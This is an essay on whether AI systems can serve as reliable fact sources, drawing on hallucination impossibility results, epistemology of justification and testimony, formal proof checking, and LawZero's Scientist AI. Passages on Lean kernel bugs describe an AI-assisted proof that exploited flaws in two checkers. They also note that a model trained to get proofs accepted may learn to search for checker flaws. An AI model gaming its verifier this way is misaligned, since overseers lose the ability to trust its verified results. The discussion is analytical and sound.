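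The argument does not apply to decidable domains, those in which a program can settle every question, because a decidable theory has no inseparable sets of this kind. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition of whole numbers but no multiplication, is decidable, and so is the elementary algebra of the real numbers. But questions in a decidable domain can still take too long to settle. Presburger arithmetic is on Xu and colleagues' list of problems that defeat models, because settling a sentence of length n can take 2 to the power 2^(cn) steps, where c is a constant. Once cn reaches 10, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

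Any finite list of questions is also decidable, since a program can look up the right answers in a table. Computability theory therefore does not rule out a reliable source of opening dates, capital cities or the doses in a hospital's drug manual. The difficulty with such questions is finding out which answers are right.

In a related theorem, *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) proves that an AI that is never wrong and reasons consistently across equivalent wordings of a problem must be able to say "I don't know". An AI that didn't have to handle the rewordings could answer the same set of problems correctly. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that the 2024 paper doesn't claim that the confidence thresholds used in practice are the kind of abstention the theorem requires.

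### An auction inside the model

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for the obstacle inside the model. The paper pictures a model's components as bidders in an auction, each holding some knowledge and competing to shape the answer. An ideal answer would have four properties:

- No component can gain by misrepresenting what it knows, whatever the others do.
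- The charges and credits that components receive for their influence add up to zero. Karpowicz interprets an imbalance as confidence that the components did not supply.
- Every component with relevant knowledge does at least as well by taking part as by staying out.
- The answer is the best one that the available knowledge supports.

Despite the paper's title, the four are incompatible only under certain conditions, mainly that the components contest a fact. In the simplest case, this means that all of them hold it.

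Two components are enough to show why. Suppose that an answer is worth one point per distinct fact, and that each component can reveal one fact or withhold it. Honest reporting forces the charges into a particular form. The only adjustable part of each component's charge can't depend on that component's own report. In this example, such adjustments can balance the account only if

value(both reveal) − value(only first) − value(only second) + value(neither) = 0

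With two different facts, the sum is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the account balances. With one shared fact, the sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and no adjustment can make the account balance.

Karpowicz acknowledges limits to this result. The account can balance if honesty only has to be advantageous on average, or if a single available answer can express all the relevant truth, as "1986" does when the question is when the museum opened. An imbalance also doesn't mean that the answer is false. In a related calculation, a toy model correctly completes "The quick brown" with "fox", but its account is still out of balance by 5.563. Merging two components on paper changes that figure without changing the model's output.

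The assumptions don't fit a system with retrieval and a checker well. The bidders are parts of one network, such as attention heads, which developers train together and which have no private interests. Retrieval adds evidence from outside the auction. Karpowicz objects that the model must still combine its components when it writes up the retrieved documents, so the tension returns at that step. That seems right, but the checker needs only the answer and the evidence, so it doesn't have to take part in the auction.

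Karpowicz proves that a program can certify that the evidence supports an answer if the answer makes finitely many claims and the program can decide whether the evidence entails each one. It can't certify truth this way, since the evidence may be false. Ordinary prose also rarely meets the condition of exact entailment, so real checkers will make mistakes that this theorem doesn't cover.

Designers can also choose which of the four properties a fact source gives up. A source that withholds every claim the checker rejects gives up the best possible answer and returns a weaker one, or none. This reduces coverage, much as soundness does in Imamura's theorem, but it doesn't force the system to say anything false.

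### Plausible text and single answers

Other critics don't rely on theorems. In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) borrow the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in at least this sense, because its designers built it to produce text that looks like human writing. They dislike the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and occasionally fails.

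The objection is right that fluent prose from a language model is no evidence of care. But a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and people rely on it because its readings follow the temperature. A language model's reliability likewise depends on whether something in the process ties its output to the facts. Predicting the next word does this only indirectly. Retrieval, checking, and training that penalises wrong answers can all strengthen the tie, and anyone can measure the resulting accuracy without deciding whether the machine cares about truth. The objection does rule out trusting a machine because it appears sincere, which is an ordinary reason for believing people.

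In *Situating Search* (2022), Shah and Bender object to systems that give users a single synthesised answer, even a correct one. They were responding to *Rethinking Search* (2021), in which Metzler and colleagues at Google proposed replacing the usual index and ranked list of pages with a single model that would answer as a human expert might. Shah and Bender argue that people use search to compare sources, get an overview of a subject and find out that they asked the wrong question, and that a single answer takes away much of what they need to do this.

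The Marley museum example supports their view. Someone who read only "1987" would have no reason to look further, but would notice that the dates conflict if they saw the Gleaner's front page listed beside the museum's own website.

Metzler and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They criticised existing language models for being unable to support their output with references to documents, and they wanted their expert system to cite sources and present a range of perspectives. A good synthesised answer could state that the Jamaican sources disagree and link to both sides, which might help a hurried reader more than ten links would. The system would still decide which disagreements to mention. Shah and Bender's objection is therefore strongest where readers can't easily tell what an answer has left out, and it would apply even if the system made no errors.

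### Never wrong, or rarely wrong

The impossibility theorems concern a system that must be right on every possible input. People who want a reliable source of facts usually want one that is seldom wrong on the questions they ask. We can infer almost nothing about this from the number of questions a system gets wrong. A system could fail on infinitely many strings that nobody will ever type and still have a negligible error rate. If one in every hundred questions users ask is the same question, a system that fails only on that question is wrong 1% of the time.

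Suzuki and colleagues compare the situation to data compression, where engineers accept codes that fail on a vast number of possible messages because those messages almost never occur. They concede that the application determines whether this is acceptable. A rare question about a drug interaction may matter more than a thousand common ones about museums, and an average over all questions would hide that difference in importance.

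The comparison also depends on nobody looking for the failures. A low error rate holds only for a particular mix of questions, and people who want a false answer can change the mix. They can search for wordings that make a system fail and use them, or publish a page on a subject so obscure that the system finds no other, as Germain did with his hot-dog championship.

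## The view that every fact source rests on something it has not checked

A table of right answers would be a perfect fact source for any finite list of questions, but somebody has to fill in the table. Whoever enters a year for the Bob Marley Museum must take it from a newspaper, a website or a witness, and can check that source only by consulting another. Philosophers have argued since antiquity that nobody can finish this checking. If they are right, the people who build a fact source cannot verify everything it relies on and can only choose what to leave unchecked.

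### One number and what it depends on

Suppose someone asks an assistant how many charm events a team at the Stanford Linear Accelerator observed in an experiment published in 1983. A charm event is a collision that produces a certain kind of short-lived particle. The assistant answers 47 and links to the article in *Physical Review Letters*. A checker finds the number in the article's summary and approves the answer.

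Hardwig (1985) asked William Bugg, one of the article's 99 authors, how the team had arrived at its results, and *Epistemic Dependence* reports his answer. About 50 physicists collected the data. The team then split into five groups, looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and used computers to isolate the 47 events. It used only 37 of these in its main calculation, because the other ten failed its rules for excluding look-alikes.

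So the number depends on the people who examined the photographs, the rules for discarding doubtful cases, the cameras, and the detectors that triggered the cameras. A doubter could check any of these. A second team could re-examine the photographs, but it would have to trust the cameras. Engineers could test a camera on a target of known size, but they would have to trust whoever measured the target.

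An unemployment figure comes through a similar chain. A news page takes it from a statistics office, the office estimates it from a survey, and the survey depends on what people told an interviewer about their jobs.

### The regress argument

Klein, in *Infinitism*, describes the general problem. Someone gives a reason for a belief, then a reason for that reason, and so on. This can go only three ways:

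- The chain never ends, so there is always another reason to find.
- A reason comes round again, and the person has argued in a circle.
- The chain stops at something for which the person has no further reason, and the stopping point looks arbitrary.

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus listed all three among five "modes" that lead to suspension of judgment. The other two are that things look different to different observers and that people, including philosophers, disagree, so a justification can't simply stop at how things look or at what everyone agrees on. Aristotle rejected the demand for a reason for everything. He wrote that people who make it "seek a reason for things for which no reason can be given", and that their own behaviour shows they don't believe in it. In 1968 the German philosopher Hans Albert named the problem the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who pulled himself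 and his horse out of a swamp by his own hair.

### Where the checking could stop

Foundationalists accept a stopping point but deny that it has to be arbitrary. They argue that nobody can complete an endless chain of reasons, and that in a circle a belief would have to support itself, so any knowledge gained by reasoning must start from beliefs known in some other way. Aristotle's starting point was sense perception, from which memory and experience develop. A foundationalist fact source would accept some entries directly, such as instrument readings and eyewitness records, and would accept other claims only if it could trace them back to those entries.

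Klein objects that one can always ask why a particular belief is a proper place to stop giving reasons. He imagines a "Wednesday Foundationalist", who holds that beliefs formed on a Wednesday need no support. Nobody holds this view, because being formed on a Wednesday doesn't make a belief more likely to be true. Real foundationalists pick better features, such as an origin in perception. But Klein argues that once they explain why that feature makes a belief likely to be true, they have given a further reason and the regress resumes. *Arbitrary Foundations?* (2015) replies that a belief is arbitrary only if no reason for it is available, and that foundationalists need not accept any such belief. This seems a fair answer to the charge of arbitrariness. The compilers of a list of trusted publishers can rely on it in daily use without justifying each entry, and still defend an entry when somebody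 challenges it.

Coherentists reject the idea that support runs along a chain. In Laurence BonJour's version, support belongs to whole sets of beliefs, and a single belief is acceptable because it belongs to a set whose members support one another. A coherentist fact source would have no privileged layer. It would accept whichever opening date best fitted its other entries, and it would drop even an instrument reading if enough other entries counted against it. But a well-plotted novel is coherent too, and so are fifty web pages copied from one original. Klein adds that coherence plays the same role here that perception played for Aristotle, so one can also ask whether coherence makes a belief more likely to be true.

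Klein himself is an infinitist and accepts the endless chain of reasons. He holds that any reason can be questioned further, but that each reason a person gives still strengthens the belief. Critics object that if reasoning only passes support along, an endless chain has no support to pass. Infinitists therefore have to argue that reasoning can also create support. A fact source that met their standard could never treat an entry as finally settled, because it would have to give another reason whenever a user challenged the last one.

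Susan Haack combines foundationalism and coherentism in a theory she calls foundherentism. The University of Southampton's *Justification* explains it with her crossword analogy. An answer gains support when it fits the answers that cross it, but a solver can't ignore the clues and fill the grid with any words that fit. The clues stand for experience, and the crossing answers stand for a person's other beliefs.

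The museum's opening date works well as a crossword entry. The clue is the photograph of the ribbon-cutting on a newspaper front page from May 1986. The crossing answers are that Marley died on 11 May 1981 and that the ceremony took place on the fifth anniversary of his death. Together they give 1986, which matches the newspaper's date. Anyone who prefers 1987 has to explain how the ceremony could appear on that front page. A fact source built on Haack's theory would test each claim against recorded observations and against its other entries. *Haack's foundherentism is a foundationalism* (Tramel, 2007) argues that her theory is a form of foundationalism, but this classification would not change how the two tests are run.

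### Testing a source by its record

An engineer might test a thermometer without any theory of knowledge, by comparing many readings with the true temperature and counting the errors. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) asks what happens when people try to test sense perception in this way.

Any check on sense perception relies on sense perception. If a friend reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the easiest check is to look. A camera could record the scene, but somebody would have to look at the picture, or at the output of a machine that read it. Even if ecologists could infer the goldfinch from theory, as astronomers inferred Neptune before they found it, the theory would depend on observations. A study that found 97% of perceptual beliefs to be true would also get all its evidence from perception.

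Alston calls such an argument epistemically circular because nobody can accept its premises without already relying on perception. The conclusion that perception is reliable is not itself a premise, as it would be in an ordinary circular argument. He thinks it plausible that arguments for the reliability of memory, introspection and reasoning are circular in the same way.

People can check most sources without circular reasoning. They can test a thermometer in melting ice and compare a newspaper's dates with court records. Checking becomes circular only when they trace it back to perception or memory, or ask about all their sources at once. Alston compares this with tying things down. We can secure any one belief as firmly as we like, but we can't also secure every rope that holds it in place.

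Alston argues that a circular argument can still justify its conclusion, provided its premises are justified. He thinks that seeing a goldfinch is enough to justify believing it is there, unless there is some special reason for doubt. The observer doesn't first need to establish that eyesight is reliable. If they did, they would also need to establish the reliability of whatever method they used to do so, and so on without end. But a circular argument for the reliability of perception can't persuade someone who really doubts perception, and nobody can reach what Alston calls full reflective justification, which requires having argued for every premise used at any stage.

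A case from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel makes this tolerance look too generous. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Roxanne's car has an accurate fuel gauge, but she doesn't know it is accurate. When the gauge reads "F", she concludes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge and the tank agree. After many such notes, she infers that the gauge is reliable. Each step is reliable and her conclusion is true, but she has learned nothing about the gauge, because she judged the tank's level by the gauge itself and so her notes could only show agreement.

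She could have filled the tank and compared the litres shown on the pump with the reading on the gauge. That test would also have relied on something she hadn't checked, the pump's meter, but it could have revealed a bad gauge.

### Facts first or rules first

Anyone who picks sources by a general rule faces a related puzzle, which Chisholm (1982) introduces in *The Problem of the Criterion* with a pile of apples. We can sort the good apples from the bad because we already know how each kind looks and tastes. To sort true beliefs from false ones, we need a rule. To test the rule, we have to see whether it sorts known cases correctly, but to know those cases we seem to need the rule.

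Chisholm describes three responses. Sceptics say that neither the rule nor the cases can come first, so we can have neither. "Methodists" start with a rule and accept whatever passes it. "Particularists" start with cases they are sure of and fit the rule to them. A methodist might adopt the rule that an institution is the best authority on its own history, and so date the Marley museum to 1987. A particularist would start from the photograph, date the museum to 1986 and amend the rule.

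Chisholm sides with the particularists. He thinks it arbitrary to begin with a broad rule, and notes that a bad one can exclude most of what people know. On his reading, David Hume's rule that knowledge of the world must come from sensations left Hume unable to know that there are trees or houses. But Chisholm admits that his own answer also begs the question. His only support for it is "the fact that we do know many things, after all", which a sceptic would deny.

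Later philosophers made the choice less stark. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, Paul Moser starts from particular judgments but keeps them open to revision, while coherentists start with both cases and rules and adjust each to fit the other. The encyclopedia notes that even these approaches seem to beg the question against a sceptic who thinks nobody can start at all. This leaves a real gap in the theory, though such a sceptic would have little use for a fact source.

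Ludwig Wittgenstein, in the notebooks published as *On Certainty*, thought that every investigation leaves some propositions exempt from doubt. He wrote, "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." A historian who compares 1986 with 1987 doesn't check whether newspapers existed in the 1980s or whether her memory of the last page she read is broadly accurate. Wittgenstein held that people neither know nor justify such propositions. Crispin Wright makes the milder claim that people are entitled to take them for granted, because inquiry would otherwise be impossible. As Duncan Pritchard observes, this seems to show only that assuming them is practical, and gives no reason to think them true. It also gives little help in deciding which propositions to exempt from doubt.

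### Taking other people's word

Most of what people leave unchecked is other people's work. Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence, from the link between smoking and lung cancer to the fault in his car's carburettor. He could look into any one of them, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He also doubts that he could ever follow the evidence for relativity, because he struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus.

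Hardwig argues that the beliefs he takes from experts are still rational, because he has good reason to think that someone else has good reason to hold them. He can check a cardiologist by asking other doctors, but this only adds more experts to the chain, and somebody at the end of it must have the evidence. He thinks a person who refused to depend on anyone would end up with crude, untested beliefs, and so be less rational than someone who deferred.

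The physicists who counted charm events depended on one another in the same way. No single person, university or laboratory could have run the experiment, and many of the 99 authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. Such collaboration was common in particle physics. Of 42 articles on the subject in the same journal over about three months of 1983, only five had a single author. Scientists seldom repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it looks wrong. Hardwig concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence for them, or the knower is the community as a whole rather than any one member.

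Plato and Locke considered testimony an inferior source of belief because the hearer depends on the reliability and sincerity of others, who are often strangers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, argues that a good reason to believe an expert is itself evidence. Hardwig had resisted this on the ground that the case for a claim gets no stronger when a layperson hears that an expert has evidence for it. Each seems partly right. A reader who learns that a competent team counted 47 events has reason to be more confident in the number, as Almassi holds. But if fifty websites repeat it, the physicists' photographic evidence is no stronger, which is Hardwig's point.

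Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert who has a stake in the outcome, lies, or covers for colleagues. Laypeople can often judge such things without understanding the science, and encyclopedias and fact-checkers include similar criteria in their rules for choosing sources. Hardwig says that when the best experts disagree, a layperson should suspend judgment or admit that any choice has no rational basis.

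### Being reliable without proving it

Reliabilists think the regress argument confuses being reliable with showing that one is reliable. In the simplest version of their theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not anyone has tested the process. Roxanne's gauge gave her the right fuel level before she thought of checking the gauge. Similarly, a fact source could give people knowledge even if its builders could never prove that its starting points were sound.

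This is a good answer to anyone who says that an unproved baseline can't yield knowledge. It is less useful to someone who has to choose between two sources and wants to know which is reliable. Alston acknowledges this difficulty in a later book, where he concedes that if crystal-ball gazing were reliable, a gazer could use its record to show that it was.

The philosopher Stewart Cohen argues that theories like reliabilism make it too easy to know that a source is reliable, as Roxanne's case suggests. One remedy is to require people to establish a source's reliability before they learn anything from it. But to do that they would need to have learned something from another source, whose reliability they would have to establish first, and so the regress returns. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no completely satisfactory solution.

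Fallibilists such as Karl Popper and Hans Albert stop looking for a guarantee. They accept a starting point that may be wrong and revise it when something counts against it. Chisholm similarly trusts the senses unless there is a positive reason to doubt them on a particular occasion.

To revise its answers, a fallibilist fact source needs a record of what each one rests on. If an archivist discovered that the Gleaner's front page carried the wrong date, the source would have to find every answer that depended on the page and withdraw or recheck it. Fallibilism also works only if mistakes in the starting point can be discovered. Roxanne could have promised to stop trusting the gauge at the first disagreement, but she would never have found one in her notes.

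### Unproved baselines are not all equally good

Baselines can differ greatly in how often they lead to false answers, even though none has a complete proof. A physics journal can therefore deserve more trust than a horoscope. Similarly, engineers have good reason to close some bridges and leave others open, although no bridge comes with a proof that it will never collapse.

Suppose a weather service and a crystal ball each predict rain or no rain for 100 days. People look out of the window every day and find the service right on 90 days and the ball on 50. This comparison relies on eyesight, which nobody has proved reliable without using it, but that doesn't make the ball as reliable as the service. A misread day can change the gap between their scores by at most two, by giving the service a point that belonged to the ball. If the two were equally good, people would have had to misread at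 least 20 days, all in the service's favour, to produce a gap of 40. Random misreadings would tend to shrink a real gap, so they are a poor explanation of a large one.

The defender also needs eyesight to read the ball, so their baseline includes both eyesight and the ball. The two conflict on 50 days out of 100.

This test is epistemically circular in Alston's sense, but unlike Roxanne's notes, it could have given the opposite result. Alvin Goldman has made a similar point about vision. If our eyes failed at random, we would notice because they would give us inconsistent beliefs. We might not notice a systematic fault, because the errors could be consistent with one another. The ball's defender could claim that eyesight has a systematic fault, but would have to explain why it favours the weather service.

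Anyone who says that all baselines are equally good is ranking them, and needs a standard for doing so. The ancient sceptics avoided this mistake by suspending judgment about which source to believe, rather than judging the sources equally believable.

Some baselines may still be tied on a particular question. Two newspapers from the 1890s might agree wherever other records survive, but give crowds of 2,000 and 5,000 for a meeting that nobody else described. Someone who trusts the first paper would have no argument against someone who trusts the second. The tie wouldn't extend to the thousands of reports that people can check, and both newspapers would still be more reliable than a crystal ball. But a careful fact source would have to give both figures for that crowd or abstain.

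## The view that the baseline can be small and explicit

If every source of facts has to accept something without proof, its builders can at least keep that part small and write it down so that outsiders can inspect it. Mathematicians have taken this idea furthest. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. Nobody will ever read all of it, but Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, accepts that it proves the theorem from the axioms of mathematics alone, because a much smaller program checked the steps.

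### How a small program checks a huge proof

In Lean, a widely used proof checker, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A core program called the kernel then checks that each step of the proof follows from a rule, an axiom or an earlier theorem.

Leo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, illustrates this with the claim that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so the person writing the proof has to supply a k that works. Lean accepts the proof with k = 1, because 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, and rejects it with k = 2, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

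Authors rarely write every step of a long proof by hand. They use other programs, including language models, to find the steps, and the kernel checks whatever these programs produce. A fault in one of these programs can waste the author's time but shouldn't get a false theorem accepted. *50 years of proof assistants* traces this design to Edinburgh LCF, a system from the decade after 1975 that could create a theorem only by applying a rule to axioms or existing theorems.

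Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is therefore one of the best uses for a language model. If the model hallucinates, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again. An invented birthday looks just like a real one, but an invented proof fails. (In undecidable domains some questions never get a proof, but this doesn't make the accepted proofs any less sound.)

### What a reader still has to trust

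Someone who relies on a checked proof no longer has to trust its author, but does have to trust four other things:

- The kernel must have no fault that lets a false proof through.
- The axioms must be acceptable. Lean's main mathematical library uses three, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. An author can add more, but a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem.
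- The computer must run the kernel correctly. Repeating the check on a different machine makes an undetected hardware error very unlikely.
- The formal statement must mean what people take it to mean.

The kernel can't help with the last of these, because it checks only the formal statement, not the claim in ordinary words. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave a translation program the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since 3ˣ⁺² is nine times 3ˣ. The program translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, because 3¹ is 3 and 3² is already 9. In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true when its first half is impossible, so the false claim became a provable theorem. The kernel would be right to accept the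 proof, but a reader who saw only the original claim and the word "verified" would believe that the answer was 51.

Such mistakes are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an AI agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics were valid Lean 89.5% of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5%. People still have to read the formal statements, though these are usually far shorter than the proofs.

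### What Claude proved about 123 software libraries

Programmers use the same method to prove things about software. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The kernel of Rocq, an older system than Lean, checked them.

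The team began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library a stream of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try millions of inputs but never all of them. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmers wrote into the code). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out these terms, which leave a good deal unproved:

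- The libraries may give wrong results. A library that unpacked every compressed file into a blank page could still meet the no-crash condition.
- Other programs may call a library in ways that the 239 tests don't, with larger inputs, or from several threads at once.
- The proofs concern a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux with a fixed amount of memory. Most laptops and phones have other processors, for which the same source code compiles into different instructions.

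Claude also found and patched bugs, so some of the proofs cover the patched code rather than the version people had been using.

In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) thinks the trusted part of such projects is still huge because it includes the models of the processor and of Linux. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved about it.

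*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a project on the messaging app Signal, AI agents at Google DeepMind wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. At 50 lines to a page, the proof would fill 130,000 pages and the trusted part 520. A team of experts could read 520 pages, though slowly, and they might miss something. The proof covers only a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out.

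There is some evidence that the remaining errors occur in the trusted part. kirancodes.me describes a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. A later test with Claude's help ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in its own code. It did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, according to the results quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026). One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

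### Faults in the kernel

The kernel is the part of Lean that most needs to be correct, and in July 2026 people found at least two serious faults in it. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). That fault let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel, where simpler attacks were already possible.

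The second was worse. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof", which Lean accepted because its kernel had skipped a check on an unusual kind of data definition. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers released a fix within an hour of the report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

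Lean users can guard against kernel faults by also running an independently written checker. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this fault, but Lean's developers report that Kumar's disproof also exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda and so passed both. Two independent checkers give good protection against an honest mistake, which would have to hit a weak spot in each by chance, but much less against an author who knows both weak spots and writes a proof to exploit them.

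Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions bugs like Lean's in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. A bad proof can also appear valid without a fault in the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof because of a fault in a function that cuts up strings of text.

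Kleppmann had written that a verified checker makes it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past". This still seems right for a model that just writes nonsense. The claim is less safe for a model rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted, since it may learn to look for flaws in the checker. A small kernel still makes recovery easier. Nobody had to re-examine any mathematics in July, because anyone could run the repaired kernel on old proofs and see which ones failed.

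### Why Lean can't date a museum

Suppose a developer gives Lean two axioms: that the Gleaner of 12 May 1986 reported that the Bob Marley Museum had opened the day before, and that whatever the Gleaner reports is true. Lean will then accept a short proof that the museum opened in 1986. Given similar axioms about the Jamaica Observer, it will accept a proof that the museum opened in 1987.

If the developer trusts both newspapers and adds that the museum opened only once, the axioms contradict each other. In standard logic, anything can be proved from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that the museum opened in 1492, even with its kernel working correctly. A baseline for everyday facts has to allow for errors in its sources, which a list of trusted publishers written as axioms can't do.

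### Recording who said what

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system called Scientist AI that leaves such room. Its main aim is safety, through an AI that understands the world without having goals of its own. Its central model, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with an output of 0.05. An ordinary language model instead gives probabilities for the next word.

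Before training, LawZero sorts the data in a step it calls contextualization. It enters direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proved mathematical results as facts. It enters everything else as a "communication act", a record of who said something, where and when, and whether they were making a claim. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues argue in *The Scientist AI* that even a false statement contains something true, which is that somebody made it. For example, it is true that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth.

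Suppose a local newspaper prints this sentence on 4 March: "The river reached 6.2 metres on Tuesday, its highest level since 1998, because the council stopped dredging, the mayor said." LawZero's rules would sort it roughly as follows.

| Part of the sentence | What can go in as fact | What the Predictor has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | The newspaper printed it on 4 March | Whether it is true |
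| 6.2 metres on Tuesday | The river gauge's reading, if the developers have its log | The level, if they have only the newspaper |
| Highest since 1998 | The output of a program that searched the log | The ranking, if there is no log |
| Because the council stopped dredging | Nothing beyond the printed words | Whether the mayor said so, and whether the mayor was right |

The Predictor treats the truth of a contested claim as a latent variable, an unknown that it infers from what it observes. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet full of pages that say the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim, but the Predictor should mainly learn more about the people who make it.

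Invented numbers for the Marley museum illustrate this inference. Suppose that 1986 and 1987 start out equally likely, and that the Gleaner's front page would be 500 times as likely to exist if the museum opened in 1986. Suppose also that the Observer's article and the museum's website would each be 8 times as likely to give 1987 if that were the right year. If those two sources are independent, the odds for 1986 are 500 / (8 × 8), or about 7.8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If one copied the other, they count as one source, and the probability rises to 98%. But if a third independent page also gave 1987, the odds for 1986 would be 500 / (8 × 8 × 8), or 500 / 512, which slightly favours the wrong year. The Predictor therefore has to learn which sources copy one another as well as which are accurate.

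### How much of Scientist AI a person could inspect

Most of the facts people ask an assistant about, such as who won a match, what a minister promised or when a museum opened, reached the public through somebody's report. No instrument can settle these questions, and even a photograph of the museum's opening gets its date from the newspaper that printed it. The measurements, program outputs and theorems in LawZero's data may form a small and explicit baseline, but answers to everyday questions depend almost entirely on the Predictor, so users have to trust it as well as the baseline.

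Fornasiere and colleagues compare their design to a proof system. A generator is free to propose hypotheses and arguments, even misleading ones, and a neutral estimator judges them. The comparison is apt, except that nobody can read a trained neural network line by line, as a programmer can read Lean's kernel. To address this, they require the generator to set out its hypotheses about causes in a form that people can inspect, and predictions must pass through this structure. If that works, a reader could see why the system favoured 1986, but couldn't check each step with the certainty of a proof.

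Somebody also has to decide what counts as a fact. LawZero's examples of factual statements include Zagreb's average temperature in 2024 and "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". To calculate an average temperature, someone must choose which weather stations to include and how to fill gaps in their records. The statement about smoking is a conclusion from decades of studies rather than a direct measurement, a program's output or a theorem. LawZero describes factual statements as derivable from accurate sources, but someone must then judge which sources are accurate, much as a foundationalist must say which beliefs need no further support.

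LawZero has a partial defence, because anything that doesn't qualify as a fact is entered as a communication act. Labelling a forged gauge reading as fact is a worse error than labelling a real one as testimony, because the Predictor then learns from a falsehood presented as fact instead of just losing a little evidence. The sorter should therefore admit very little as fact, although this leaves even more to the Predictor. It should also be careful with attributions, because a web page that quotes the mayor shows only that the page carried the quotation.

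Then there is the output. A probability of 98% for 1986 is not a verification, and people who asked for verified facts would still have to choose how much risk to accept. LawZero's position is that nobody can generally be sure whether a hypothesis is true, so a well-calibrated probability is the right thing to give. This is a good reply. If statements that the Predictor rates at 98% turn out true 98% of the time, it would supply exactly the accurate confidence that the engineers' rule for abstaining needs. (The full system can also return "no prediction", but it does this when an answer might cause harm, not when the evidence is thin.)

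The calibration is hard to test. People can compare the forecast for Montreal with the weather on the day, but they have no way to check an estimate for the 1890s crowd on which the two newspapers disagreed. Users would have to assume that accuracy on questions people can check carries over to those they can't.

Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component planned at increasing scale. They give no figures for the Predictor's accuracy. Their safety argument relies on a trained estimator answering hypothetical questions about the effects of its own answers, and they say that getting one to do this is still an open problem. LawZero also mentions a mathematical bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, and accepts that the proposal's assumptions need to be tested by experiment. That bound concerns safety, and even a perfectly safe Predictor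 could give the wrong year for the museum.

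## The view that the baseline should be a public procedure

Any list of accurate sources, including the one LawZero's developers would need, rests on somebody's judgment. People who think the list is wrong can read it but may have no way to change it. Some people therefore want to base trust on a public procedure, a set of published rules for deciding what to accept, which outsiders can use to challenge a decision. On this view, errors in the baseline, which fallibilists expect, are acceptable as long as people can find them and get them corrected.

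### How Wikipedia decides what to print

Wikipedia's volunteer editors ask whether a reliable published source supports a statement. No panel of experts rules on whether it is true. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025) describes the main rules. The Verifiability policy requires that readers be able to trace information to a reliable published source. The "No original research" policy forbids editors to add their own unpublished analysis, and a separate guideline explains how to judge which sources are reliable.

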